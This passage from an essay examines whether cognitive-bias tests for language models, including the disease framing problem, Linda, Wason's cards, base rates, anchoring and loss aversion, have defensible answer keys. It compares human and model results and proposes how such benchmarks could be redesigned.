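Lim and colleagues then had each model consider the opposite framing, write itself guidelines for a fair answer, and revise its first reply. This resembles showing a person both descriptions, and on BBQ it reduced the difference between framings by 92 per cent on average. However, the models also had guidelines for fairness, and these alone could have moved many answers to "unknown" under both framings. Testing the method without the guidelines would show how much the second framing contributes.

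### Thorstad's concession

The philosopher David Thorstad defends language models against several allegations of cognitive bias. He takes a vindicatory approach, trying to show that behaviour labelled a bias is a reasonable response to the task or to the agent's limits. But in the first version of his paper he accepted framing as a real bias. He argued that there is good evidence that models show framing effects, and that these effects are undesirable (Thorstad 2024, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*). The programmes in the disease problem stay the same when their description changes, so it looks irrational for a model to favour a different one. By accepting this bias, he also answered the common complaint that defenders of the vindicatory approach explain away every error.

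His evidence came from Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), they gave a problem of the same type to three models, and each model chose one programme in the positive version and the other in the negative version. When they retested Google's Bard in August 2023, its choices were consistent. This evidence is thin because they report only one choice for each model and version. A model that picked at random would switch programmes between versions half the time, so with three such models, all three would switch one time in eight.

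The concession is missing from a later version of the paper, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, where Thorstad lists framing among the alleged biases that still need assessment but does not say that framing effects are harmless. The later version defines a cognitive bias in a model as something that would be a cognitive bias in a person. By that definition, the dispute over human framing effects applies to models too. A model that switches its choice under the original wording is biased only if people who switch are biased, and some of those people may have switched because they read "200" as "at least 200".

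Framing effects are undesirable in practice, whatever one thinks of that dispute. A health official who asks a model to compare two programmes would not want the answer to depend on whether the prompt described how many people would be "saved" or how many would "die". But the remedy might be to write a clearer question rather than to improve the model's reasoning.

### Rewriting the disease problem

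A designer can make the disputed readings much harder to defend. Both versions would begin by saying that 600 people will die without treatment, that a person is saved if and only if he or she does not die, and that a coin toss decided which of two equivalent wordings to use. The options would then be:

- **"Saved" version:** Exactly 200 people will be saved and exactly 400 will not be saved; or there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that none will be saved.
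- **"Die" version:** Exactly 200 people will not die and exactly 400 will die; or there is a one-third chance that none of the 600 will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will die.

The full description rules out the "at least" reading, and the coin toss means that the wording is no evidence of what the author recommends. The designer should also vary which programme comes first. If swapping the order of the programmes moves the model's choices by 15 points and swapping the verbs moves them by 10, there is little reason to single out gains and losses as the cause.

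A remaining difference between the two versions would violate description invariance, but it might not reduce the expected number of lives saved. The programmes save the same number of people on average, so a model with no real preference could choose between them based on the verb. To test whether the model would still follow the wording when that meant saving fewer people on average, the designer can change the sure option to save 190 people in the "saved" version and 210 in the "die" version, leaving the gamble unchanged.

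Suppose the model now chooses the sure programme in 80 of 100 replies when that programme saves 190 people, but in only 30 of 100 when it saves 210. No consistent attitude to risk can justify choosing the programme less often when it saves more people. This result would be good evidence of an error, but it would not show that the model values gains and losses in the way prospect theory describes.

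The closest available human figure for the version that saves 200 is DeKay's gap of about 10 points with complete descriptions. A model with a gap of 50 points on that version would match the 1981 participants, but they read a different question. It would be about five times as sensitive to the wording as DeKay's participants, who read nearly the same question as the model.

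## Is the marked answer right in the Linda, card and base-rate problems?

The Linda problem, Wason's card task and base-rate problems each have one marked answer that follows from logic or probability theory, unlike the disease problem. Critics rarely deny that the answer follows, but they say participants thought they were answering a different question.

### Linda and the conjunction rule

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda to 142 undergraduates as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent of the undergraduates chose the second answer.

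The marked answer is the first, because of the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 20 of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers and 18 of those are active feminists, the probability is 2 per cent for "bank teller" and 1.8 per cent for "feminist bank teller". People can reasonably disagree about how likely Linda is to be a bank teller, but whatever figure they choose, they can't consistently rate "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller".

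Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. They also considered that people might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", because the other option mentions feminism. On that reading, choosing the feminist bank teller is not an error. They tried several versions of the question to make such readings less natural.

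| Version | Reading it discourages | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | None | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | "Bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist" | 82% |
| "Bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | The same | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on | "Probable" as "plausible" | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students who had taken several statistics courses) | "Bank teller but not a feminist" | 36% |

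Tversky and Kahneman found that people rated the "whether or not" statement higher than plain "bank teller", although the two are equivalent. They suggested that many people took the phrase as a hint that Linda had some leaning towards feminism. So even the 57 per cent may include people who misread the question.

Their experiment with a die is harder to explain away, because the task had no personality sketch and did not use the word "probability". The die had four green faces and two red ones, and participants chose a sequence that would win them $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green at the start. Any series of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one, so the shorter one is at least as good a bet. But the longer one has a larger share of green and looks more typical of the die, and 65 per cent of the 125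 people who played for real money chose it.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that the Linda problem confuses people mainly because "probable" can mean plausible, credible or supported by the evidence in ordinary speech. They relied on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant. Nobody needs the description of Linda to apply the conjunction rule, so a listener who assumes the description is relevant will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes use of it.

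Eighteen students in Munich answered the Linda problem, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained the German word for "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 rule-breakers gave no mathematical paraphrase at all. This is useful evidence about how people understand the word, but the sample is small, and some students may have chosen paraphrases that fitted the ranking they had just given.

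The word "and" can also mislead. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" is not limited to people who are both. *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (Hertwig, Benz and Krauss, 2008) examines this ambiguity. Tversky and Kahneman had checked how people understood their connectives in a problem about the tennis player Björn Borg, where 72 per cent of participants ranked "lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "lose the first set". A separate group sorted possible match results and almost always used the standard reading, in which both events must happen. However, that problem used "but", which is less ambiguous than "and".

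Both sides agree that people make fewer errors when asked for frequencies, such as how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had reported a marked reduction with a question about health, and *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001) cites later work that found the same with the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman thought that frequencies make it easier to see that one group contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that people are just less likely to take "how many" in a non-mathematical sense.

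Both explanations could be partly right. The die experiment shows that people can violate the conjunction rule without misunderstanding a word, but it cannot show how many of the original 85 per cent violated it that way. The answer key is correct if "probable" has its mathematical meaning. But the 85 per cent figure is a poor human baseline for violations of the rule, because it probably includes people who were judging plausibility instead.

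The same ambiguity affects models, because the text they learn from uses "probable" in both its everyday and mathematical senses. In the experiments in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025), models often chose the conjunction, and their answers varied from run to run. Reading "probable" as "plausible" might explain a stable preference for the conjunction, but not why the same model sometimes changed its answer. To test the conjunction rule, a designer could instead ask how many of 200 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement.

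### Wason's cards as a search for evidence

Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The psychologist Peter Wason asked people which cards they would have to turn over to find out whether a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other" is true. The marked answer is D and 7. A D without a 3 would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D on the back. Nothing on the back of the 3 or the F could break it.

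Few people give this answer. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird reported in 1970 that 46 per cent chose the two cards named in the rule, 33 per cent chose only the first of these, and 4 per cent chose the correct pair. The usual criticism is that people look for cases that would confirm the rule when they should look for cases that would refute it.

Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, replied that people may treat the cards as a sample from a larger population. People would then want to know whether D and 3 go together in general, and would turn over the cards they expect to learn most from. Similarly, a gardener who suspects that a fertiliser turns leaves yellow would check the plants she has fertilised, and perhaps find out whether the yellow plants had been fertilised. Checking the history of every green plant would take much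 longer, and would usually reveal another plant that never had the fertiliser.

The model compares two hypotheses. Under dependence, every card with p (here, D) also has q (here, 3). Under independence, q is equally common on cards with and without p. If both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. A card's value is how much of this uncertainty turning it over should remove on average.

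Let 10 per cent of cards have p, and let q occur on 20 per cent of the cards without p. Turning over the p card will certainly reveal q under dependence, but only 20 per cent of the time under independence. The overall chance of seeing q is therefore

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

Seeing q raises the probability of dependence to 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. If the card does not have q, dependence is false and no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.39 bits, so the card reduces uncertainty by 0.61 bits on average. The first column of the table gives this figure for all four cards, and the other two columns give it when p or q is more common.

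| Card | p on 10%, q on 20% of the rest | p on 10%, q on 30% of the rest | p on 50%, q on 50% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (D) | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| q (3) | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| not-q (7) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| not-p (F) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of figures, the two best cards are the ones people most often choose, and the supposedly useless 3 is worth slightly more than the 7. But raising one probability from 20 to 30 per cent puts the 7 ahead of the 3, and when p and q are both common, the two best cards are the ones logic requires.

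Oaksford and Chater's explanation therefore works only if people assume that p and q are rare. Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen reported in 2000 that people do tend to assume this when they hear a statement like "if p, then q". The assumption is sensible for most everyday claims, because most properties that people mention belong to a minority of things. It is less clear why people would apply it to letters and numbers on cards.

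A more basic objection is that the rule may cover only the four cards on the table, in which case the back of the 3 is irrelevant, however rare the letters are. Jonathan Evans and David Over objected that Oaksford and Chater's account was normatively wrong, and Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater's reply, *Rational Explanation of the Selection Task* (1996), offers an equivalent measure to meet Evans and Over's objection and defends the model's assumptions against Laming's. Their account plausibly defends people who take the rule as a general claim, but it does not make 3 a correct answer for someone who understands that the rule covers only these four cards.

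People do far better on the card problem when it uses a social rule, such as "anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21". Most see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. We also have less reason to dispute the marked answer here, because the rule is taken as given and the task is to catch people breaking it.

### What models do with the cards

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new versions of the card task to people and to several models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards. The people did not do significantly better than chance overall, although the slowest 15 per cent beat chance on realistic rules. The models generally did better than people, and also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

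In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad used an earlier version of these results to defend Chinchilla, which gave the logical answer no more than about half the time on any type of rule and often chose the q card. He argued that this pattern roughly fits Oaksford and Chater's model, so anyone who accepts their defence of human card choices should be at least as willing to accept it for Chinchilla.

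The fuller results count against Thorstad's reading but do not rule it out. The models chose the p and q cards together less often than people did, and more often chose a card on which the first part of the rule was false. That card is uninformative both in Oaksford and Chater's model and in logic. However, Lampinen and colleagues caution that the pattern of errors depends on how they convert a model's probabilities into answers, and some alternative methods make the errors look more human.

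Thorstad also argued that Chinchilla could learn the logical reading quickly, because its answers shifted towards logic after what he describes as five rounds of pretraining with rewards. But Lampinen and colleagues instead describe examples placed in the prompt, which do not change the model's parameters. They report mild improvements overall, with larger ones on simpler tasks. The evidence that Chinchilla had a good grasp of the logical version of the card problem is therefore weaker than Thorstad's description implies.

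Newer models more often give the logical answer. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 problems with arbitrary rules and 80 with rules about what people must or must not do. The models they tested included reasoning models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Without any examples in the prompt, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all the problems about conduct and 70 per cent of the arbitrary ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 99 and 60 per cent respectively. Both are open-weight models from 2025. People do far worse on arbitrary rules, with fewer than 10 per cent typically succeeding.

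Most of the remaining errors differed from the classic human one, which is to leave out the card that could falsify the rule. On arbitrary rules, gpt-oss-120b chose that card 95 per cent of the time, but it also picked unnecessary cards, choosing about 2.2 cards in total per problem when the correct answer was two. This may be because it sometimes read "if" as "if and only if", which would make all four cards matter, since a 3 without a D would also break the rule. Abe and colleagues count any extra card as an error, so the score does not separate faulty logic from a different reading of "if".

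### Base rates and where the case came from

A base rate is the share of a population that has some property. Base-rate neglect is the error of giving the base rate too little weight when judging an individual case. The experiment with engineers and lawyers is the classic demonstration, but medical tests make the arithmetic clearer.

Suppose that 1 per cent of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 9 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. The probability that someone with a positive result is ill is therefore

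9 / (9 + 89) ≈ 0.09

Someone who ignores the base rate might answer 90 per cent, which is the chance that an ill person tests positive.

The usual objection is that 1 per cent is the right starting point only if the person was picked at random from the general population. Doctors usually order tests for people with symptoms. If half of the patients a doctor sends for this test have the disease, then 1,000 patients will produce 450 true positives and 45 false ones. The probability of illness after a positive result is then 91 per cent, so the answer that looked like base-rate neglect is almost exactly right. Bayes' rule applies in both cases, but the correct prior depends on how the patient came to be tested.

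Gigerenzer's *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) listed base-rate neglect among the supposed errors that do not violate probability theory. The sampling objection applies to the engineers-and-lawyers problem too. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that the sketches had been drawn at random from a larger set, but they had written some to fit a stereotype. In a 1988 experiment by Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank, participants drew the sketches from an urn themselves and paid more attention to the base rate.

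This result suggests that some participants in the original experiment doubted the random draw or overlooked it. But anyone who accepted the instructions should still have based their estimate partly on the make-up of the group. The size of the human error is also uncertain. Lampinen and colleagues note that base-rate neglect depends on context and experimental design, and that several studies have found the opposite effect.

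A benchmark designer can avoid most of the dispute over base-rate problems by stating that the person was chosen at random from the population the base rate describes. If the problem doesn't say this, "it depends on why she took the test" is a better answer than the marked one.

### What would make a standard correct?

These disputes reflect a more general one about what gives normative standards their authority. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments could not show that ordinary people are fundamentally irrational. He thought that theories of good reasoning must rest on people's considered intuitions, much as a linguist's grammar rests on the judgments of native speakers. He accepted that people can make mistakes, misunderstand a question or lack training, but he thought a theory that found their basic competence faulty would discredit the intuitions it was based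 on.

Cohen's argument is consistent with most people getting the Linda problem wrong. Many of Tversky and Kahneman's participants accepted the conjunction rule when someone explained it, and one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion". Cohen could treat the original answer as a slip and the later agreement as the considered intuition. But his argument doesn't extend to language models, because nobody bases the theory of probability on models' considered intuitions.

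Gigerenzer, by contrast, objected that Kahneman and Tversky applied rules without regard to content, and that they assumed one view of probability when statisticians hold several. Some frequentists think that probabilities apply only to repeated events, so the probability that a particular woman is a bank teller has no meaning for them. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that he had misrepresented their position, and that judgments of frequency also show large biases.

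In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper, students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and their median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median answer was 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so at least one group's estimates must have been badly wrong, although no student gave contradictory answers because each saw only one question. The frequentist objection does not apply, because both questions ask for a count.

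Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, were more likely to give the marked answer to the Linda problem and the abstract card task. If the usual mistakes came from intelligent interpretations of the question, one might expect higher-scoring students to make them at least as often.

This is evidence for the standard answer keys, but not proof. Students who do well on admissions tests have practice at guessing what an examiner wants, so they may be more likely to treat a story about Linda as an exercise in probability. The pattern also fails on some base-rate problems, where Stanovich and West found that abler students were no more likely to use the base rate. They took such cases as a reason to re-examine the standard answer.

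A similar argument about models would be weaker still. Larger and newer models give the marked answers more often, but their developers train them on textbooks and solved problems that contain those answers. Strong models may therefore agree because of this shared training material, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence that the answers are right.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

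In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) tested seven models from 2023 ten times on each of 12 tasks, including Linda, Wason's cards and a question about a positive AIDS test. They defined rational reasoning as following the rules of logic and probability, so a model that treated the cards as Oaksford and Chater suggest would have counted as biased.

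The study recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it resembled a typical human response. GPT-4 gave correct answers with sound reasoning in 69 per cent of its replies. GPT-3.5 made the most human-like errors, but these made up only 22 per cent of its replies, and another 44 per cent were wrong in other ways. Every model made more errors that people do not typically make than human-like ones. Some models' replies contained arithmetical mistakes or contradictions, and the largest Llama 2 model produced objections to the Linda problem as a harmful stereotype.

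Rewording also affected the models differently from people. Three of the tasks had versions that people find easier, but the models improved only on the AIDS problem, and the Llama 2 models didn't improve even there. A low score in this study is therefore poor evidence that a model shares the human tendency the task is meant to reveal.

A high score can also hide faulty reasoning. Bard, an early Google chatbot, answered correctly in 59 per cent of its replies, but about two fifths of those contained faulty reasoning. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would still count them as correct.

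Someone can sometimes get the card task right without following any logic, by choosing the cards named in the rule. Many people tend to choose those cards even when the rule contains a "not", a tendency called matching bias. If the rule is "if a card has a D on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other", the named cards, D and 3, are also the correct ones. In Abe and colleagues' problems about conduct, the smaller gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could reveal a violation 92.5 per cent of the time when the rule named it, but only 47.5 per cent when it did not. The larger gpt-oss-120b chose it every time in both cases, which is much better evidence that it was checking for violations.

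A model may state the conjunction rule correctly without checking whether it applies. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changed the Linda problem by adding to the description that she is active in the feminist movement. The options were that Linda is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement, so the second option was certain. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 chose "bank teller" and explained that a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts. That explanation fits the original problem, but it was irrelevant here because neither option was a conjunction. This is a single example, and o1 may have made the mistake because it had memorised the famous puzzle.

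A designer who wants to find out which standard a model follows needs questions on which the standards disagree. For the cards, she could describe a large deck, say that the four cards are a random sample from it, and ask which two would be most informative about the whole deck. She could make p and q as rare as in the first column of the table above in one version, and as common as in the last column in another. A model that follows Oaksford and Chater's theory should choose p and q in the first version and p and not-q in the second. A model that always chooses p and not-q may be applying the logical rule or repeating the textbook answer. A new problem with the same structure but no cards would help to tell which.

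## When is it an error to use an anchor, a prior or a past cost?

Someone who relies on a number they have just read, on how common something was in the past, or on money already spent makes an error only if they give that information more weight than it deserves. A test that penalises them for using it may therefore be penalising sensible reasoning. Wason's task raises the same doubt, because a person who turns over the D and the 3 may be making a logical mistake or sensibly looking for evidence. Tests of choice have a further problem, because a person may turn down a gamble only because of what they want, not because of a reasoning error.

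### Thorstad's argument

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad bases his argument on defining a model's bias as something that would be a bias in a person. If a defence shows that people make no mistake when they respond to a task in a certain way, it should also apply to a model that responds that way, unless some difference between models and people undermines it.

A defence based on the meaning of a question, such as the "at least" reading of the disease problem, applies to any reader, including a language model, but one based on human limits needs new evidence before it can be applied to models. For example, Dorst excuses some people who expect a streak to end, on the grounds that they remember only a summary of earlier outcomes. That excuse doesn't apply to a model with the whole sequence in its prompt.

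Thorstad also thinks that models can help to defend people against the charge of irrationality. If two very different kinds of agent show the same apparent bias, perhaps the behaviour is a reasonable response to the task, since it would be surprising for both to make the same mistake. This argument is less convincing because the models learned from human writing and could have picked up the mistake from it.

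Thorstad does not expect every alleged bias to disappear. Kahneman once complained that critics with similar views saw only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". The first version of Thorstad's paper answered this complaint by conceding the allegation of framing effects, and the later version still leaves open several allegations against models, including base-rate neglect and confirmation bias.

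### A prior counted as availability bias

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people saw a list of 19 famous female actors and 20 less famous male ones, and later recalled it as having more women than men.

Psychologists now distinguish between what a person remembers and how easy it feels to remember it. In a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and others, people who had to list twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to list six. The first group had produced more evidence of assertiveness, but the difficulty of recalling it seems to have misled them. Relying on remembered information is often sensible. For example, a doctor who has seen 1,000 similar cases, 850 of them harmless, should expect the next one to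 be harmless too.

Lin and Ng (2023), in *Mind the Biases*, trained BERT, a small Google language model from 2018, to classify descriptions of pairs of drugs. It could choose one of four types of interaction or "negative", meaning no interaction, and 85.2 per cent of the cases in the data were negative. The researchers then took 20 sentences from each of the five classes and replaced the medical terms with "N/A". They argued that an unbiased model could only guess, so it should choose each label 20 per cent of the time. A label's availability bias score is

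|share of answers with that label − 20%|

The score omits the sign, but we can still work out the shares. After full training, the score for "negative" was 52.0, which implies a share of either 72 per cent or minus 32 per cent. A share cannot be below zero, so the model must have answered "negative" 72 per cent of the time. The table gives the implied share for each training set size, along with the model's F1 score for detecting interactions in ordinary sentences.

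| Training examples | Bias score for "negative" | Implied share of "negative" answers | F1 on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7% | 12.4% |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7% | 56.2% |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0% | 74.6% |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72.0% | 80.4% |

The model with the lowest bias score was almost useless, and the most accurate one had the second-highest.

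Thorstad objects that a uniform guess is the wrong standard, because a model that has learned that most pairs do not interact should still expect no interaction when the useful words are missing. He adds that 72 per cent is below 85.2 per cent, so the model may have relied too little on its experience. He names the model as GPT-3, but Lin and Ng used GPT-3 only to write paraphrases for another test. The 20 per cent also depends on how many labels the designers chose. If they had merged the four types of interaction into one, a uniform guess would be 50 per cent, and the same answers would score 22 instead of 52.

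Thorstad is right that a uniform guess is the wrong comparison, but so is 85.2 per cent. Lin and Ng counted only the model's top label for each sentence, so if the sentences had contained no information, the best guess would have been "negative" every time. But some clues remained, such as the words "competes with", and 80 of the 100 sentences came from descriptions of real interactions. The fully trained model must have labelled at least 52 of those 80 as negative.

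Whether the model overused its prior depends on how strong the remaining clues were. In the data, the odds are about 5.8 to 1 against an interaction. If a phrase is three times as common in descriptions of interactions as in other descriptions, the odds against fall to 1.9 to 1, and "negative" is still the best answer. If it is 20 times as common, the odds become about 3.5 to 1 in favour of an interaction, and a model that still answers "negative" gives the prior too much weight. To show a bias, researchers would have to measure how well the remaining words predict the true label and then show that the model responds to them too weakly.

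Researchers could also train the model on equal numbers of examples from each class, so that past frequency no longer favours "negative". Lin and Ng built such a training set but argue that "negative" can still act as the majority label, because the sentences with that label are more varied. A preference for "negative" after balanced training would be better evidence of a bias than the 52 points, because Thorstad's defence would not apply.

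### Nearly correct code as an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent after the number 10 and 45 per cent after 65. The estimates therefore differed by 20 points, which is 36 per cent of the 55-point difference between the anchors. A random number gives no information about the United Nations, so its influence on the estimates is hard to defend if people knew that it was random.

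Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. According to Thorstad, two decades of studies that traced people's thinking found no sign that people did this in the early experiments. People seem to adjust, however, from starting points they choose themselves. Many people asked when George Washington was first elected president start from 1776 and move upwards. Their typical answer is about 1786, close to the true date of 1789, so this is a good way to estimate. House buyers offer more when the asking price is higher, which is reasonable because the asking price is evidence of value. Thorstad concludes that an anchor's influence is a bias only if the anchor is arbitrary or gets too much weight.

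He applies this to *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, where Jones and Steinhardt tested two models that complete computer programs, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. For each programming problem, they wrote a faulty function that began with the first few lines of a correct solution and then made an error, such as printing every input. They put this function before the real problem, added the same correct opening lines after the problem, and let the model finish. Accuracy fell, and when the prompt included at least one line of the correct solution, the first line of the faulty function's loop appeared in 32 to 61 per cent of Codex's answers.

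Thorstad replies that the faulty function was relevant because it shared its opening with a correct answer. The models had also learned mostly from code by people who were not trying to mislead anyone, so it was reasonable for them to treat earlier code as helpful. A programmer would also use a colleague's half-finished function.

But the prompt also described the task in English and gave examples of inputs with their correct outputs. These were better evidence than the faulty function, because a programmer could have used them to check the code and seen it fail. Only 3 to 11 per cent of Codex's outputs both used the loop and were correct. This suggests that Codex relied too much on the faulty function, although it solved only about a third of the original problems, so it may not have been able to make the check.

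Codex's behaviour in another experiment by Jones and Steinhardt is harder to justify. Before the function Codex had to complete, they placed one from an unrelated problem and gave it a single useless line, such as "return False" or a command to raise an error. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9 per cent to between 2.4 and 10.6 per cent, depending on the line, and it repeated the useless line in 62 to 93 per cent of its answers. They describe the test as inspired by the framing effect, but the unrelated function is closer to an arbitrary anchor than the nearly correct code is.

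Even this behaviour is an error only for some purposes. In a real file, one unfinished function may well follow another, so repeating the line could be a reasonable prediction of what comes next. But it is a bad answer to someone who asked for working code, and Jones and Steinhardt acknowledge that predicting likely code can conflict with what the user wants. Thorstad's defence therefore works better for a model judged as a predictor of text than for one judged as a programming assistant.

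A more direct test would vary how reliable the earlier function is. One version of the prompt would say that the function had passed all its tests, and the other would say that it had failed most of them. A model that copied from the function equally often in both versions would be ignoring evidence about how much to trust it.

Jones and Steinhardt also tested GPT-3 on 14 estimation questions, each with a true statement as the anchor. For example, they told it that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles and then asked for its length. Moving towards the anchor can be correct, since anyone who would have guessed 800 miles should guess higher. But 67 per cent of GPT-3's changed estimates were equal to the anchor. A river longer than 1,000 miles cannot be exactly 1,000 miles long, so such an answer is wrong however relevant the anchor is. The test was small, and on average 41 per cent of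 the outputs were gibberish.

### Forecasts with a known answer

Researchers can measure overuse directly when they decide how informative the past is. Bini and colleagues did this with a forecasting task from a 2023 study by Afrouzi and others. Each new value in a series depends on the one before it:

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + random noise

If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. Someone who forecasts 30 is treating the series as if ρ were 0.6, which gives the latest value three times the correct weight.

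The models saw a graph of 40 past values before their first forecast. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if ρ were higher than it was, especially when it was low, as people do. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the true ρ when forecasting one step ahead but overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead.

When Bini and colleagues told the larger models the form of the equation and that ρ was between 0 and 1, the models' one-step forecasts became more biased. Part of that change could be reasonable. With 40 values, an estimate of ρ near zero has a standard error of about 0.16. Someone who knows that ρ cannot be negative, and who initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, should expect a ρ of about 0.13 even if the estimate from the data is exactly zero. Only a change larger than this prior justifies would be an error.

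### Risk, losses and waiting

There may be no true value to compare a choice with. Under expected utility theory, a person should multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total, but those utilities depend on the person's own preferences. A cautious person can therefore rationally turn down a bet that makes money on average.

A pattern of choices can still be hard to defend. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. Many people refuse bets like the first, but hardly anyone would want to refuse the second however large the prize.

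Loss aversion is the usual explanation for refusing the small bet, but researchers disagree about how general it is. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that losses outweigh gains in some situations but not as a rule, and that much of the supposed evidence shows only a reluctance to change things. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and others covered 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses counted about 1.96 times as much as gains on average. Gal and Rucker could accept that figure, because an average can't show that the effect is general.

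Large replications of prospect theory do not settle the matter either. Kai Ruggeri and others (2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated 94 per cent of the items, though with somewhat smaller effects. But most of those questions compare gains with gains or losses with losses.

Some of this dispute appears in the sources that benchmark designers cite. For loss aversion, Malberg and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Eyal Ert and Ido Erev, who describe earlier results as mixed and list six features of experiments that make loss aversion more likely to appear, including high stakes and presenting the safe option as the status quo.

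Even if people give losses twice the weight of gains, they may not be making a mistake. If losing $100 would upset someone twice as much as winning $100 would please her, she has reason to take that into account. It would be a mistake if she were wrong about how she would feel, or if she changed her choice when someone described the same outcomes differently.

Impatience can also be a matter of taste. A common example of inconsistency is preferring $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. After 30 days, a person with these preferences would want to switch to the $100. But her choices can make sense if she thinks any delayed payment has a 10 per cent chance of never arriving, however short the delay. The $110 tomorrow is then worth $99 on average, which is less than $100 today. The payments in 30 and 31 days both carry this risk, so they are worth $90 and $99, and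 the later one is better.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless include risk attitude, loss aversion and time preference in their rationality benchmark. One of their questionnaires asks about risks in areas such as money, health and recreation. They report that models are far more concerned than people about moral and health risks. This difference might matter to a company choosing a model to give advice, but it does not show that the model is more or less rational than people.

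### Mugs and unfinished projects

The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one owns it. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had just received a mug typically wanted about $5.25 to sell it, while people without one would pay less than $3. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap disappeared when participants answered anonymously and first practised with the pricing procedure. They suspected that people in the earlier experiments had misunderstood the procedure, perhaps asking high and bidding low as they would when bargaining. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden also found no gap for mugs in 2011, but found one for lotteries under the same procedure.

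The size of the endowment effect depends on the procedure and the goods. No single price for a mug is wrong, because people may value it at any amount, but Zhou and colleagues score the effect by accuracy, which requires a right answer. A fairer test would compare the same model's buying and selling prices when it has no reason to bargain.

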